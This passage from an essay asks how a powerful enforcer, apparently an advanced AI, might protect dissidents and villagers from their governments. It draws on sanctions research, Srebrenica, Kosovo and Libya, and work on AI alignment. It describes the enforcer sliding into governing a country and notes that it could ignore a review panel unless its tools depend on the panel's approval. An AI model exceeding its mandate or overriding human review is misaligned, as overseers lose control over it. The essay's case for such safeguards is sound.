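A minimal order that controlled access to goods such as new medicines, cheap energy or advanced AI could offer more of them to societies that treated their critics better. Rawls objected even to such rewards, but the evidence on penalties is a more practical reason for caution.

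In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg judged that about a third of 204 attempts to use sanctions since 1914 had at least partly succeeded. The political scientist Robert Pape had already disputed their scoring in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He accepted only 5 of the 40 successes they had claimed in an earlier edition, and rejected most of the others because he thought force or the threat of it had decided them.

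Sanctions can also hurt the people they are supposed to help. Peksen (2009), in *Better or Worse?*, found that governments under sanctions between 1981 and 2000 tortured, killed and imprisoned more people. Rulers may protect the police and the army from shortages and let everyone else go without. Peksen found more harm when many countries imposed sanctions together than when one acted alone, so weak enforcement may not explain the harm. Other countries often keep trading with the target, and an enforcer that stopped them might make things worse.

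Private buyers can impose a milder penalty by buying less from abusive states. Peterson, Murdie and Asal (2016), in *Human Rights, NGO Shaming and the Exports of Abusive States*, found that abuse reduces a country's exports only when it is publicized. An enforcer that published reliable evidence of abuse to buyers might be able to leave the penalty to them.

Rewards have a different flaw. A government that can trade prisoners for concessions has a reason to arrest more people. The United States lifted sanctions on Belarus's national airline in return for the release of the 52 prisoners. The deal was good for them, but more than a thousand political prisoners remained in jail. An order would do better to reward a society for holding no political prisoners than to reward each release.

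### Shielding people where they live

A shield would let the villagers stay at home. The UN tried to provide one in 1993, when it declared the Bosnian town of Srebrenica a safe area. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran the town and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. The few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers there could not stop them.

Stronger protection has worked better. After Saddam Hussein's army crushed a Kurdish uprising in northern Iraq in 1991, American, British and French troops set up a safe zone there, and hundreds of thousands of refugees came home. Foreign aircraft patrolled the region for the next twelve years, while the Kurds ran their own affairs and Saddam stayed in power in Baghdad. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013), in *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, found that larger peacekeeping forces in Africa were associated with far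 fewer killings of civilians. Srebrenica therefore mainly shows how weak protectors fail, and it is little evidence that an enforcer able to disable every weapon near the village would fail too.

A government that could no longer shoot the villagers might cut off their water, cancel their residence permits or close their school. The enforcer could treat cutting off water as another attack on their lives. It would have more trouble justifying action over the school, because governments can close schools for ordinary reasons.

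### Removing rulers

In 2005 the UN's members endorsed the responsibility to protect, the principle that each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state is "manifestly failing" to do so and peaceful means are inadequate, the others are prepared to act through the Security Council, by force if necessary. The attack on the village is ethnic cleansing on a small scale, but imprisoning one journalist falls far short of any of the four crimes.

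The principle grew partly out of Kosovo, a mostly Albanian province of Serbia. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 without the Security Council's approval. Serbian forces drove out roughly 850,000 Kosovo Albanians, most after the bombing began. NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians. Serbia then withdrew, and most of the refugees returned within weeks. Albanian extremists took revenge on Serbs and Roma, perhaps 200,000 of whom fled. Slobodan Milošević remained president of Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro, but he lost control of Kosovo, which the UN governed for years afterwards.

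In March 2011, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya from Muammar Gaddafi's army but ruled out an occupation. NATO kept bombing until rebels killed Gaddafi that October. By then, militias from Misrata had emptied Tawergha, a mostly Black town of about 40,000 people, accusing its residents of fighting for Gaddafi. Libya later returned to civil war. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that a limited mission to protect civilians had drifted into regime change.

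Kuperman (2013), in *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?*, estimates that NATO's campaign in Libya made the war about six times longer and multiplied its deaths at least sevenfold. The estimate assumes that, without NATO, Gaddafi would have won quickly and would not have carried out a massacre in Benghazi, the rebels' main city. Defenders of the intervention think a massacre was likely, and nobody can know whether it would have happened.

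An enforcer could avoid many of these harms. It would not need to bomb from high altitude, and it could protect Serbs and Tawerghans from revenge as readily as it had protected others from their governments. But if it deposed a government, it would still have to decide who should rule next. The UN took over in Kosovo, while outsiders left Libya without a working state. An enforcer therefore has a strong reason to stop particular attacks and leave the rulers in office, unless they order new attacks as fast as it can block them.

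### When non-interference lapses

Ramsahoye would allow non-violent action against a regime that uses non-interference to lock its members in. This condition covers the journalist, who is physically locked in, but it fits the villagers badly, because the gunmen want them to leave. The requirement of non-violence is also flawed. An enforcer might need a little force to save the village's three hundred people, but it could bring down a whole government without hurting anyone, by persuading officials to resign or citizens to stop obeying. Bringing down the government is far more intrusive, so a thin order needs to limit what the enforcer tries to achieve as well as how much force it uses.

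Ramsahoye's commitment to non-violence may not be firm either. The same article says that if tools for spreading a culture become stronger than the defences against them, cultures bent on taking over the others would have to be excluded from the order, "or even" eliminated. A ruler who wanted to crush a minority religion could easily describe it as such a culture.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, written before chatbots were in wide use, Gabriel (2020) asks which values AI should follow when people reasonably disagree about morality. He suggests human rights as a broader, shared standard, since people in Islamic, Confucian, African and Western traditions have defended them, each for their own reasons. He argues that encoding one group's doctrine would impose it on everyone else. Following each society's own values would also be inadequate, because some societies support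 oppressive practices, conflicts between groups would continue, and AI crosses borders.

Gabriel acknowledges that this leaves many questions unanswered. Rights against being harmed have wide support but give an AI little guidance about what else to do, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mostly concern what states owe people, so it isn't obvious what they require of a machine.

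In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) choose the narrower set and propose building AI systems that do not violate people's rights against harm. Such a rule limits what an AI may do to people but does not specify whom an enforcer should rescue. If every AI followed it, governments would find it harder to use machines as guards, censors or informers, and the enforcer would not have to invade anyone. The villagers would gain little, since the rule applies only to AI systems and the gunmen are human.

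Whether the rule would help the boy depends on whether hiding the outside world from a child counts as harming him. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A matter of principle?*, argue that the principles an AI follows must be justifiable to the people it affects. Under that standard, the elders' approval of his tutor's lessons would no longer be enough. The lessons would also have to be justifiable to the boy.

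### From one journalist to a whole country

Suppose the enforcer frees a jailed journalist and forbids the police to arrest him again. The ministry can still cancel his press licence, freeze his bank account and warn printers not to work with him, and a prosecutor can charge him with tax fraud. To protect his work, the enforcer would have to supervise licensing, banking and the courts, and other critics would ask for the same protection. Within a few years, the enforcer might be governing the country without anyone having proposed that it should.

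How likely this is depends on every step. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of leading to the next, the chance of going all the way is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each chance is 50%, the total falls to about 3%. Safeguards need to make several steps much less likely, but they don't need to make any single step impossible.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes how a first step can make the next more likely by making it easier. Once a city has paid for street cameras, for example, it costs little more to keep the recordings. Similarly, an enforcer that had learned to open one prison cell could open every cell in the world with almost no extra effort.

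History gives examples in both directions. Protecting civilians in Libya turned into overthrowing the government within months, but the patrols over northern Iraq lasted twelve years without foreigners governing the Kurds. (The United States did invade Iraq in 2003, mainly for other reasons.)

Several rules could make the slope less steep:

- **Act only when the victim asks.** This would keep the enforcer from rescuing people who don't want its help. It would not limit the number of requests, and someone else would have to be able to ask on behalf of small children.
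- **Keep to a fixed list of abuses.** Judges can stretch a list without changing a word. The European Court of Human Rights called its founding treaty "a living instrument" in 1978, when it condemned the birching of a teenager on the Isle of Man. In 2024 it held that Switzerland's weak climate policy had breached the right to private and family life. Some of this growth has protected people whom the original drafters overlooked, but societies that gave up their armies in return for a short list would want a say in any addition.
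- **Prefer help that comes to an end.** If the enforcer takes the journalist abroad at his request, its job is mostly done. If it protects his career at home, the job may never end.
- **Make every intervention expire.** The enforcer could stop the gunmen at once, but would need permission to stay longer than, say, two weeks.

People should decide whether to give that permission, and the voting rule matters a great deal. For example, five reviewers might vote independently, each with a 90% chance of approving a justified intervention and a 20% chance of approving an unjustified one.

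| Votes needed | Justified interventions approved | Unjustified interventions approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.03% |

A unanimity rule prevents almost every mistaken intervention but also leaves many people without the help they need, as Security Council vetoes have done. Requiring four votes out of five looks like a better compromise in this example, though the figures are invented. Real reviewers would not be independent if they all relied on the enforcer's summary of the facts, so they would need the raw evidence and a chance to question the villagers. They should also come from different kinds of society, including illiberal ones, and none should rule on their own government.

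An irresistible enforcer could ignore a panel that could only complain. The enforcer's builders would have to make its weapons and other tools depend on the panel's approval after the first two weeks, and prevent it from changing that arrangement. The gunmen might wait out the two weeks, so the panel would need to vote before that period ended.
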